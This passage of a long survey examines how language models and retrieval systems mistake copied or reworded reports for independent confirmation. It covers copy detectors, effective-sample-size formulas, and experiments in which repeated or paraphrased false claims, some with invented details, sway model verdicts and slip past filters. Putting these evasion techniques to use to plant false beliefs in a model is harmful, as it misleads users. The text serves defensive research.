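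*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader rule for summarising long financial reports. Its prompt tells the model to merge claims only if they express the same proposition and agree on details such as the entity, metric and reporting period. Claims with conflicting values, periods or trends stay separate. In the fire example, the metric would distinguish deaths from injuries, but the model would still have to judge whether a claim with "at least" expresses the same proposition as one without it.

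The rule seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Zhou and colleagues tested linking tables to text, planning the summary and adding examples, mostly with GPT-5 nano. They did not test merging on its own or report its accuracy. Their system also merges repetitions within one report, where names and definitions are likely to be more consistent than across reports from different publishers.

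*MELD* (2026), a method for combining the memories of several AI agents, adds a check on context, so it keeps a US rule and a similar EU rule as related but distinct claims. It merges two claims with different identifying keys if they are similar enough, their contexts are compatible, and a classifier finds no contradiction. That last condition is weaker than two-way entailment. "47 killed" and "at least 30 killed" don't contradict each other, so this condition alone wouldn't keep them apart.

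### What the two errors do

Merging all six fire passages into one claim with P4's wording would make it look as if six sources reported 47 deaths, and would omit the earlier figure and the injuries. Using P1's wording instead would omit the final death toll.

A false merge can also hide a conflict. CAMS tests for contradictions only between claims that it did not merge. SCEPTER looks for them only in pairs of claims whose word similarity is between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it treats two claims as duplicates, even if one is labelled "increases" and the other "decreases". Two sentences that differ only in that word could therefore become one claim, with both papers listed in support of the same finding.

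False splits make one finding look like several. SCEPTER counts the remaining claims for and against a hypothesis to report which way the evidence points. Suppose one finding supports the hypothesis and two oppose it. If the supporting finding appears in three wordings that the system fails to merge, the count becomes three to two in favour, when it should be two to one against.

In CAMS, a false split weakens a claim instead, because the system treats the number of supporting documents as a sign of importance. At the strict threshold, the claim of 47 deaths splits into two claims with one document each, while the claim of "at least 30" keeps all three of its documents.

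*MELD* treats a false merge as more dangerous than a false split. That seems right for comparing sources, because a false split leaves both claims intact and a later step can still join them. Undoing a false merge requires going back to the separate claims and their quotations.

### Is a claim with five papers stronger than a claim with one?

After merging, Bâra and Oprea treat a claim supported by five papers as stronger evidence than a claim supported by one. They describe the merged sources as independent, but the merging step doesn't test this. It compares the papers' claims without checking where their evidence came from.

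They remove duplicates because a well-established finding often appears in reviews, textbooks and original studies, and counting each appearance would exaggerate the evidence. But the five papers behind a merged claim could be one trial and four reviews that cite it. In that case, merging reduces five claims to one, but listing all five papers as sources still exaggerates the evidence.

Other parts of SCEPTER count papers too. Its score for how well the literature supports a hypothesis is

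*E* = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*N* + 1.5 *N*₅) / 10)

where *N* is the number of papers kept for the hypothesis and *N*₅ is the number from the last five years. A single recent trial gives 0.20. Adding four recent reviews of that trial raises the score to 0.56 without adding any patients. SCEPTER also grades a recommendation as strong if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, and a trial together with a meta-analysis that includes it could meet that rule.

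Five psychologists who assessed the system rated the adequacy of its evidence 4.9 out of 5, but the questionnaire had no question about whether the papers shared data. Five separate trials with the same result would justify more confidence than one trial reported in five papers. The merged claim would look the same in either case, as one sentence with five papers attached.

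## When do several sources count as more than one?

In medicine, a reader can often tell whether several papers report the same study, because clinical trials have registration numbers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of erenumab, a drug that reduces the frequency of migraines. One paper gives the main results of the STRIVE trial, and a later paper analyses the same data further. A third paper comes from ARISE, a trial with a different registration number, so the three papers have two evidence roots.

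The later STRIVE paper can still be useful. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. But any flaw in STRIVE, for instance in how it measured migraines, would affect both papers, and only a separate trial such as ARISE could expose it.

A separate trial also has to test the same claim to count as another source for it. For example, one claim that Krishna and colleagues use is about giving the cancer drug olaparib to patients after their first course of treatment. A positive trial in relapsed patients is independent evidence, but it doesn't support that claim.

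### One report with two copies, or three independent reports

Suppose someone wants to know whether managers had locked the exits at Hartwell, and puts the chance at 20% before reading anything. That is the same as odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports that the exits were locked. Suppose also that the newspaper is three times as likely to print this if it is true as if it is false. This number is the report's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

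new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one report, the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. If three newspapers investigated separately and all reported locked exits, the odds are 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, a probability of 27/31, or about 87%.

Now suppose the second and third newspapers reprinted the first one's article. Once that article existed, they would have reprinted it whether or not the exits were locked, so each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reader sees three articles, but the odds stay at 3 to 4 and the probability at 43%.

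The 87% depends on the newspapers being independent in a strict sense. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper in formal epistemology, defines sources as independent when each one's report depends only on the fact it is about, and not on other reports or other facts. So if we already knew whether the exits were locked, we would learn nothing more from one newspaper's report about what the others will print. The calculation also gives all three newspapers the same likelihood ratio, and it leaves out any newspaper that looked into the exits and printed nothing.

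The 43% estimate depends on the assumption that the editors who reprinted the article checked nothing. If one of them phoned a survivor first, and would have dropped the story after a denial, that reprint has a likelihood ratio above 1 and is partly independent evidence. We usually can't measure these ratios for a particular newspaper and claim, so the gap between the percentages matters more than their exact values.

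*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a system that sees only the reports can't always assign a claim the correct probability, however carefully it reads them. In the proof, a claim starts with a 50% probability, and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, the correct probability is 70%. If they are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so the system has to give the same answer to both, and that answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

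### Reports that are partly dependent

Many reports fall somewhere between copies and independent accounts. A newspaper might rewrite an agency story but also phone the hospital. For numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that *n* dependent ones are worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace the result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

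To see where the formula comes from, suppose ten analysts estimate the cost of the Hartwell fire from the same insurer's survey. Each estimate includes the survey's error and errors from the analyst's own misreadings. Averaging the estimates reduces the effect of the misreadings but not the survey's error. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of *v* / *k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

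If half of the error variance comes from the survey, *r* is 0.5, and the ten estimates count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. A hundred would count as 1.98. No matter how many analysts read the survey, their estimates never count as more than 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution, all estimates have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation. For example, no single value of *r* would fit the fire passages, because P2 copies P1 but P4 has its own root. It makes more sense to apply the formula within each group of passages that share a root.

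Claims that are either true or false need a different calculation. Shao and colleagues worked out exact values for a simple case in which two independent sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. It also shows the error of two simple rules, measured as the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the correct one.

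| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula | Error from counting every report | Error from counting one report per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 |

The formula gives slightly too high a count when reports are neither fully independent nor pure copies. Counting each source once, a common remedy for copying, is exactly right only if a source's other reports are pure copies. At a correlation of 0.3, it does worse than counting every report, partly because it uses only the earliest report from each source. Using the majority of each source's three reports instead lowers the error at that correlation from 0.0235 to 0.0052.

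Bara tested the formula's logic on reports that a small language model wrote. The model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue from three figures. A program then combined the estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, combined as if they were independent, it did so only 26% of the time, because the extra reports made the range much narrower but hardly more accurate. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, the same method produced a range that contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

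Allowing for the shared memo helped a great deal, but coverage still fell to 85% in places. The model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo, which made the reports more alike than the memo alone would explain. Once Bara also allowed for these repeated mistakes, coverage returned to between 94% and 95%. Bara's figures give a correlation of 0.33 from the shared memo alone and about 0.81 with the repeated mistakes included. By the formula, 32 reports are worth 2.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.33 and 1.2 at 0.81. Having one model read the same page repeatedly therefore adds very little evidence.

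Philosophers and political theorists have found a similar limit in juries. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), whose work Bara draws on, showed that this can fail when jurors all see the same body of evidence. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of five, even perfectly competent jurors will be wrong in those cases, however many jurors there are.

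### Similar wording, shared information and truth

These calculations need to know which reports depend on each other. In news that is hard to establish, partly because people confuse several different properties. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, keep four apart:

- textual similarity, or how much wording two articles share
- information dependence, or whether one article takes its information from the other
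- source independence, or whether the reporters gathered their information separately
- truth, or whether the claim is correct

Each can occur without the others. Two reporters who separately question officials at the factory gate might both write "at least 30 killed" without copying. P5 could share no wording with the fire service's statement and still be based on it. Two newspapers might both work from one press release, without either taking its information from the other or gathering its own. Two reporters who do gather their own information can still both be wrong.

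Software can measure the wording and use it to estimate dependence. Metales and colleagues do not try to establish the other two properties. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from a public collection of news from 2017 to 2019, covering 6,877 outlets. Their software found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The linked articles formed 12,243 chains, most with only two outlets, although 165 had more than ten.

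They also labelled 150 of the linked pairs by hand, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 pairs shared licensed content such as columns, 8 shared a press release, and in one pair an outlet had republished the other's article. The remaining 27 were mistakes in which the software had matched standard text such as login pages. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of these mistakes and left the overall share at 18.9%.

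The true share of dependent articles is probably higher. The sample held about 28% of the collection, so many articles had copies outside it, and the software detected only shared wording. The articles also predate language models that make rewriting easy, so today's news may contain more reworded copies.

### Two ways to detect a copy

The 18.9% figure comes from a method called shingle hashing. The software takes the first 2,000 characters of an article and lists every run of five consecutive words, called a shingle. It compares two articles by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Comparing all pairs directly would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the software reduces each list to 64 numbers, chosen so that the share of matching numbers estimates the Jaccard similarity. It links articles from different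 outlets if the estimate is at least 0.6, and it joins linked articles into chains.

Chains can group articles that don't belong together, as they can with claims, but that was rare here. In chains of three or more, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

Metales and colleagues tested the method on altered copies of 200 articles. For one set, they edited each article as a local paper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The software linked 92% of these copies to the originals. For another set, the language model phi4 rewrote each article in its own words while keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of these rewrites to the originals, nor any by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing a single word can alter five shingles, so a thorough rewrite shares almost none with the original.

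To catch rewrites, the researchers look at what a later article adds. A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures of the original, whereas a reporter working separately tends to find another witness or a new number. Let *E*(*x*) be the set of names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in article *x*. The novelty of a later article *r* compared with an earlier article *o* is

*N*(*r* | *o*) = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| / |*E*(*r*)|

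or the share of items in *r* that are missing from *o*. The test treats *r* as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose a later article about the fire contains ten such items. If eight are also in the agency's story, the novelty is 0.2 and the article counts as a copy. If only three are, the novelty is 0.7 and it counts as separate.

This entity-novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when the researchers told phi4 to add invented details. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs that two of the researchers both labelled as independent reports of the same event. Plain rewrites had lower novelty than independent reports in 98% of comparisons. A simple comparison of weighted words separated plain rewrites from independent reports about as well.

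The test did much worse on ordinary journalism, catching only 11 of 63 pairs (17%) of real articles that drew on the same source. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release often add new names and figures, which makes the result look like independent reporting. The researchers had left out obvious copies, so all of these pairs shared little wording. Even so, shared wording was a better guide than names. Ranking pairs by shared wording put a same-source pair above an independent one 90% of the time, compared with just over 60% for the entity tests. A much lower threshold for shared shingles might therefore work better when two articles are known to be about the same event.

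Counting names also ignores what an article says about them. If one article says a minister confirmed a report and a later one says the minister denied it, both can contain the same names, and the test would then treat the later one as a copy. A system that filtered passages this way before looking for contradictions could discard one side of a conflict.

Embeddings gave mixed results in two constructed experiments on detecting shared origins. Bara took reports that came from either one memo or four, and had software phrase their reasoning in similar or dissimilar words. With the usual method of grouping reports by embedding similarity, changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four altered it by only 0.04. Embeddings did better in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), which used product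 texts in several genres, some written from a single advertising brief and others from separate tests. Embeddings sorted every text correctly, while shingle hashing missed every group with a shared brief.

Product texts written from the same brief also repeated the same three facts, so similar meaning reliably indicated a shared origin. Bara deliberately removed that connection. In natural news, the connection is weaker than in the product texts but still present. On Metales and colleagues' pairs of real articles, embedding models and similar tools ranked the same-source pair higher 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

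### Removing copies before a model judges the claim

Even an imperfect detector may be worth using, because some language models accept far more lies when they see three copies of a report instead of one. Metales and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only the earliest news report from each detected chain. A language model judged whether a claim was true after reading either the filtered reports or all of them, up to ten.

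The largest test used 15,084 real news articles, with a claim inserted after the first line of each. There were 500 true claims and 171 false ones. The researchers spread the false claims in several ways:

- Copying: one article and ten real reprints of it.
- Rewording: one article and ten rewrites by phi4, either plain or with invented details.
- Collusion: two outlets that make the same false claim in separately written articles.

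Both detectors ran on the articles, and two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, acted as judges. The table gives the share of claims they accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, copied | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
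| False, collusion | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The filter blocked most copied and reworded lies. The result for copied lies is too favourable, though, because the researchers had found those chains with the same shingle hashing that the filter uses. The result for reworded lies doesn't have this problem, since shingle hashing alone linked none of them and the improvement comes from the entity-novelty test.

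The filter reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had been accepting some true claims because they were repeated. The filter did not help against collusion, because the two outlets had not copied each other. In that case, Llama 3.2 accepted as many false claims as before but fewer true ones, so the false share of what it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

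In an earlier simulation that included two stronger judges, the researchers drew each detector decision at random, using the rates they had measured, instead of running the detectors. The filter lowered acceptance of copied lies from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It helped Flash least because Flash tended to accept a single report anyway. Across all four judges, the filter lowered acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average.

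The simulation also shows that missing one copy can make the filter fail, because the judge then receives what looks like a second source. A detector that catches 92% of copies still has a 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57% chance of missing at least one of ten. The detectors did better on the real articles, partly because their misses were concentrated in a few sets of rewrites, and partly because they could link a copy to another copy as well as to the original.

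Without the judge, a rule that accepts any claim with two separate chains behind it accepted only 1% of copied lies on the real articles, but 99% of colluding ones. It also accepted only half of the true claims, because the other half had a single source. The researchers chose that share, but any rule of this kind rejects true news that only one outlet has.

These tests differ somewhat from a deployed system. The judges read only the outlet's name and the claim, not the article. Many of the claims were about invented people, so the judges had no other way to tell whether those claims were true.

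### Grouping passages by their evidence root

Metales and colleagues group whole articles into chains. Liu and colleagues argue that the grouping should depend on the claim, because one document can draw on several roots. Suppose P2 repeated the agency's death toll but added an account by its own photographer, who had seen locked exits. If the agency had also reported locked exits, citing an inspector, P1 and P2 would have one root for the death toll and two for the exits. A filter that removed P2 as a near-copy of P1 would lose the photographer's evidence, which is another reason to split passages into claims before comparing sources.

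Counting the groups isn't enough either, because it matters which statements belong together. Suppose four passages quote witnesses to the Hartwell fire, and the question is whether the alarm went off:

1. "I was on the factory floor when the fire started."
2. "I heard the alarm."
3. "I was in another town that day."
4. "I never heard an alarm."

If one witness says they were on the factory floor and heard the alarm, and another says they were miles away and didn't hear it, the alarm probably rang. If instead the witness on the floor didn't hear it and the one miles away says they did, it probably didn't ring. Both cases contain the same four statements, two from each witness, so the conclusion depends on which statements came from the same witness. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For statements grouped by source, they recommend keeping all the distinct content in each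 group, removing only the copies, and limiting how much any one group can contribute.

A system therefore has to group the sources correctly, and sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to do that. Suppose two newspapers each print "Officials say 47 people died." Both may have used the fire service's statement, or one may have asked the fire service and the other a coroner who had counted the bodies separately. The text is identical in both cases, but the first has one root and the second has two. Liu and colleagues prove that a rule based only on text can always find the roots if, and only if, no two possible situations produce the same text from different roots. When that condition fails, text can still be a useful clue, but it can't settle every case.

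The missing information has to come from outside the wording of the claim. Metales and colleagues suggest using the evidence journalists already use, such as agency credits, datelines, registers of media ownership, publication times and shared errors. Trial registration numbers serve the same purpose in medicine. A system can store this information in a provenance graph, a map of which documents drew on which others.

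In the position paper *Counting copies as evidence* (2026), Rahadi proposes a RAG system that accounts for copied sources. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the system would estimate the provenance graph, calculate an effective number of independent pieces of evidence, check how far copies inflate its confidence, and give clusters of copies less weight when it combines answers.

Provenance graphs have limits too. Bara points out that two documents with no recorded connection may still share a source, and that separate datasets can sample the same population. If a system gives independent sources more weight, publishers also have a reason to hide what they copied. Even with a complete graph, the system would need to estimate how strongly reports with a common root depend on each other, which is the *r* in the formula.

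### What wrong grouping does to an answer

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the grouping affects a model's answers. They took four 40-word excerpts from one document, all supporting the same side of a yes-or-no question, and gave them to a model either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. They then calculated the supported answer's share of the total probability the model gave to "yes" and "no".

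Splitting the document into four records made one original source look like four (a false split) and raised that share by 10 to 33 percentage points. In the reverse test, merging excerpts from four separate sources into one record lowered the share by 9 to 32 points. Both effects appeared in all four models tested (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) and on two sets of questions.

Some of this effect came from formatting, because four records have more headings and labels than one record does. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of slots, labels and tokens, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 comparisons still showed an effect in the expected direction, but only 12 were statistically clear.

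Among the product texts, splitting those from one advertising brief into separate records increased their influence on three of the models, by 10 to 27 points, but reduced it by 4 points on Mistral-7B. For texts from independent tests, order mattered far more than grouping did on average. With Qwen3-8B, four separate records had 41 points more influence than one merged record in the original order, and 50 points less when the researchers reversed it. Correct grouping can control how many records each root gets, but with models like these it doesn't ensure that the roots influence the answer equally.

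## Do language models mistake repetition for confirmation?

Many language models mistake repetition for confirmation, although the effect varies widely between models and questions. P2 and P3 reprint P1, so they should add nothing to a reader's confidence. Researchers can test whether a model treats copies as confirmation by adding copies of a passage and checking whether the model's answer changes. Five teams published versions of this test in 2026, and their results seem to contradict each other at first.

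### Claims the model cannot check

Before testing their filter, Metales and colleagues measured how four models react to copies. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Each report contained only an outlet's name and a sentence such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima." The model then had to answer true or false. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

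| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
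| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

No model accepted more than 1% of the claims when given no report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more claims when given three copies of a report from different outlets than when given one. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims with a single report, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to be statistically significant.

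The rise alone doesn't prove that the models made a mistake, because three reporters could easily write the same short sentence independently, and nothing in the prompt ruled that out. The note is a better test because it identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 still accepted about as many claims with the note as without it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, and three reprints of one story deserve the same trust as one report. But with the note, it accepted none of the claims, and none of the true claims about invented people either. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

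Forcing a choice between true and false made this look worse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it chose that for every claim with the note, which is reasonable. The forced choice had also mostly hidden an effect of copying. With the third option available, the model called 11% of the claims true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

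The models responded to different cues. Llama 3.2 accepted more claims only when the copies came from different outlets, while phi4 responded to both extra copies and extra outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to varied wording, which is weak evidence of separate reporting. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict.

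Prior knowledge limited the effect but didn't remove it. When the false claims contradicted facts the models had probably learned in training, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of true updates to old facts also rose, from 5% to 20% for phi4 and from 6% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Copies on one side of a conflict

In a RAG system, the copied claim often competes with another one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) two tables about an invented person, company or other subject. The tables differed in one value. For example, a civil registry might give one date of birth for Sarah Kim, and a social media user another. They asked the models to choose between the two values and measured how much probability each choice received.

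With one table on each side, the models tended to follow the government office over the social media user. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the probabilities moved:

| Change to the social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users each have their own copy of the table | 34 points |
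| Both users' names appear above a single table | 6 points |

Printing the table twice made every model favour the social media side, even when both copies came from one user. When both users were named above a single table, the models kept their original preference. Two users vouch for the value whether the table appears once or twice, so most of the 34-point shift came from the repeated text and only a little from the second user.

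This seems to clash with the results for invented people. Both teams tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in the test with invented people it accepted none of the claims that one outlet had printed three times. The difference may come from what each team measured. A true-or-false verdict changes only when the model's probabilities cross a threshold, whereas Schuster and colleagues recorded every shift in probability between two answers. Their tables also ran to about a dozen lines, so a second copy added much more text than a repeated sentence did.

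### Paraphrases compared with distinct documents

Real search results rarely contain only exact copies. The GroupQA dataset from *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web passages for each. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten passages opposing its original answer. The passages were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document.

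Paraphrases of one argument changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. The gap ranged from 6 to 12 percentage points across DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and a Gemini 2.5 model. Naphade concludes that paraphrasing one argument can be more persuasive than adding independent support.

In the same results, however, the answers that changed did so after fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers than paraphrases did when there were only one or two passages, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of passages grew.

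So a single paraphrase was weaker than a single distinct document, but paraphrases changed more answers overall because they changed more of them later on. Part of that advantage may come from quantity. The dataset has only about 4.5 documents on each side of a question, while a language model can write as many paraphrases as the test needs. If the distinct documents ran out at four or five and the paraphrases continued to ten, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. Naphade doesn't explain how the test handled questions with too few documents.

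The early lead of distinct documents calls for similar caution. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that replacing one document with one paraphrase lowered the share of correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points. A single passage contains no repetition, so something else must have caused the drop. Paraphrasing may have made the text less useful.

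A safer version of Naphade's claim is that many rewordings of one document can change an answer at least as often as the distinct documents a search happens to find. This matters for RAG because a search can easily return many rewordings of one story. But it doesn't imply that a paraphrase affects a model's answer more than another source would.

### Repetition when every passage agrees

Ross and colleagues gave models only sources that agreed with each other. They asked 1,900 questions about fictional events, and every passage contained enough information to answer correctly. The models received copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres (news, social media, corporate text, encyclopaedia and blog). The table gives the share of correct answers.

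| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference. Five genres produced 17% to 47% more correct answers than five copies, a gain of 12 to 25 percentage points. On 252 questions whose documents never stated the answer in its expected wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43% with five copies and 65% with five genres, so the advantage didn't come only from finding the exact answer in the text.

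Much of the gain that Ross and colleagues credit to diversity may come from one clearly written document, because every set of five genres includes an encyclopaedia article. Given a single document, the models together answered 80% of questions correctly from an encyclopaedia article and 53% from a social media post. Gemma 3 12B scored 82% with one encyclopaedia article, slightly better than with all five genres. The three Llama models scored 70%, 84% and 85% with one such article, and adding the other four genres raised those scores by 2 to 7 points. The comparison is rough because the single-article results come from a somewhat different set of questions.

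The experiment also could not test whether repeating a wrong answer misleads models, because no passage supported one. It measured only correctness, so a model could have become more confident with each copy without changing its score.

### Why the results differ

In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without conflict, which helps explain the different results. They built graphs that connect scientific claims to the studies behind them. Several paths can link one study to a claim, for example through its results, its conclusion and an entry in a table, so a system that follows all three finds the same study three times.

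Wang and colleagues asked each model how likely 200 invented claims were to be true, given evidence that came along one path, five paths from one study, or five paths from five studies. They kept the wording of the evidence the same. They also set one supporting study against one opposing study, and then repeated the supporting study along five paths.

| Probability given to the claim | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
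|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| Five paths from one study | 90.0% | 95.0% | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Five paths from five studies | 90.1% | 95.4% | 89.1% | 79.6% |
| Change when one side of a conflict is repeated | +27.8 points | +0.1 points | +4.7 points | +5.5 points |

Repetition can sway a model when studies conflict even if it has no effect when they don't. Without conflict, repetition didn't affect Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B became almost as confident after five paths from one study as after five separate studies, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became less confident. Once there was an opposing study, Qwen3-1.7B moved by 28 points and sided with the repeated study far more often. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini moved towards the repeated side, though neither changed its verdict, and Qwen3-4B hardly moved.

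Ross and colleagues found that repetition had almost no effect, while Schuster and colleagues found a large one. The availability of a rival answer probably explains much of this difference, because an extra copy can sway a model between two answers but not when every passage gives the same answer. Conflict doesn't always strengthen the effect. When Naphade started with one passage for each side, further passages changed fewer answers and paraphrases lost some of their influence. Llama 3.1 70B then responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, although paraphrases still had more influence in some cases for smaller models.

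The model's original view matters too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that outside answers were more persuasive if the model already considered them likely. Successive pieces of evidence also had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition should have the most effect when a model has no firm view of its own, as with the invented people.

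Asking a language model how many sources it has is a poor check on how it used them, because a model can count sources correctly and still weigh them incorrectly. Given five paths from one study, Qwen3-8B reported five sources, yet its confidence fell. GPT-5-mini almost always reported one source, yet its confidence also changed. Krishna and colleagues describe a similar gap in medicine, where models can recognise that papers come from the same trial and still give them too much credit.

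### The comparison with people

In psychology, the illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge repeated statements as more true. *CogBias* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The effect occurs even with statements that people know to be false. Schuster and colleagues compare their results to this effect, as does Naphade.

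Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the comparison more directly by repeating claims in a simulated social media feed. They asked models to rate each claim's truth and several other qualities. If repetition raises all the ratings equally, the model is responding to familiarity in general, and not judging the claim to be truer in particular. Each of the four models behaved differently:

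- Gemma 3 4B gave repeated claims higher ratings for truth specifically.
- Qwen2.5 7B gave them higher ratings for everything.
- GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and was slightly sceptical of repeated content.
- Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities.

Processing ease can't explain all the results on copied reports either. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims that one outlet printed three times, though it should have accepted them if familiar text were enough. Its behaviour looks more like what economists call correlation neglect, in which people treat related reports as independent. Shao and colleagues cite research on correlation neglect and the related illusion of consensus as their reason for telling models to count each source once.

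The two errors need different remedies. Telling a model which sources share an origin could correct it if it counts outlets, but may do little if it responds to repeated text. The experiments with copies measured only the models' answers and probabilities, so they can't show which process produced them.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The models discussed so far in this section date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Shao and colleagues tested four newer ones on the hidden-fact problem from the previous section, where each source issues three reports. The prompt stated exactly how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, and the model had to give a probability. The table shows how many independent reports each model treated as equivalent to three agreeing reports from one source.

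| Correlation within a source | Correct worth | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 2.18 | 0.78 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted and even treated three pure copies as worth 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna gave three reports less weight than one report deserves because it stayed too close to the starting probability.

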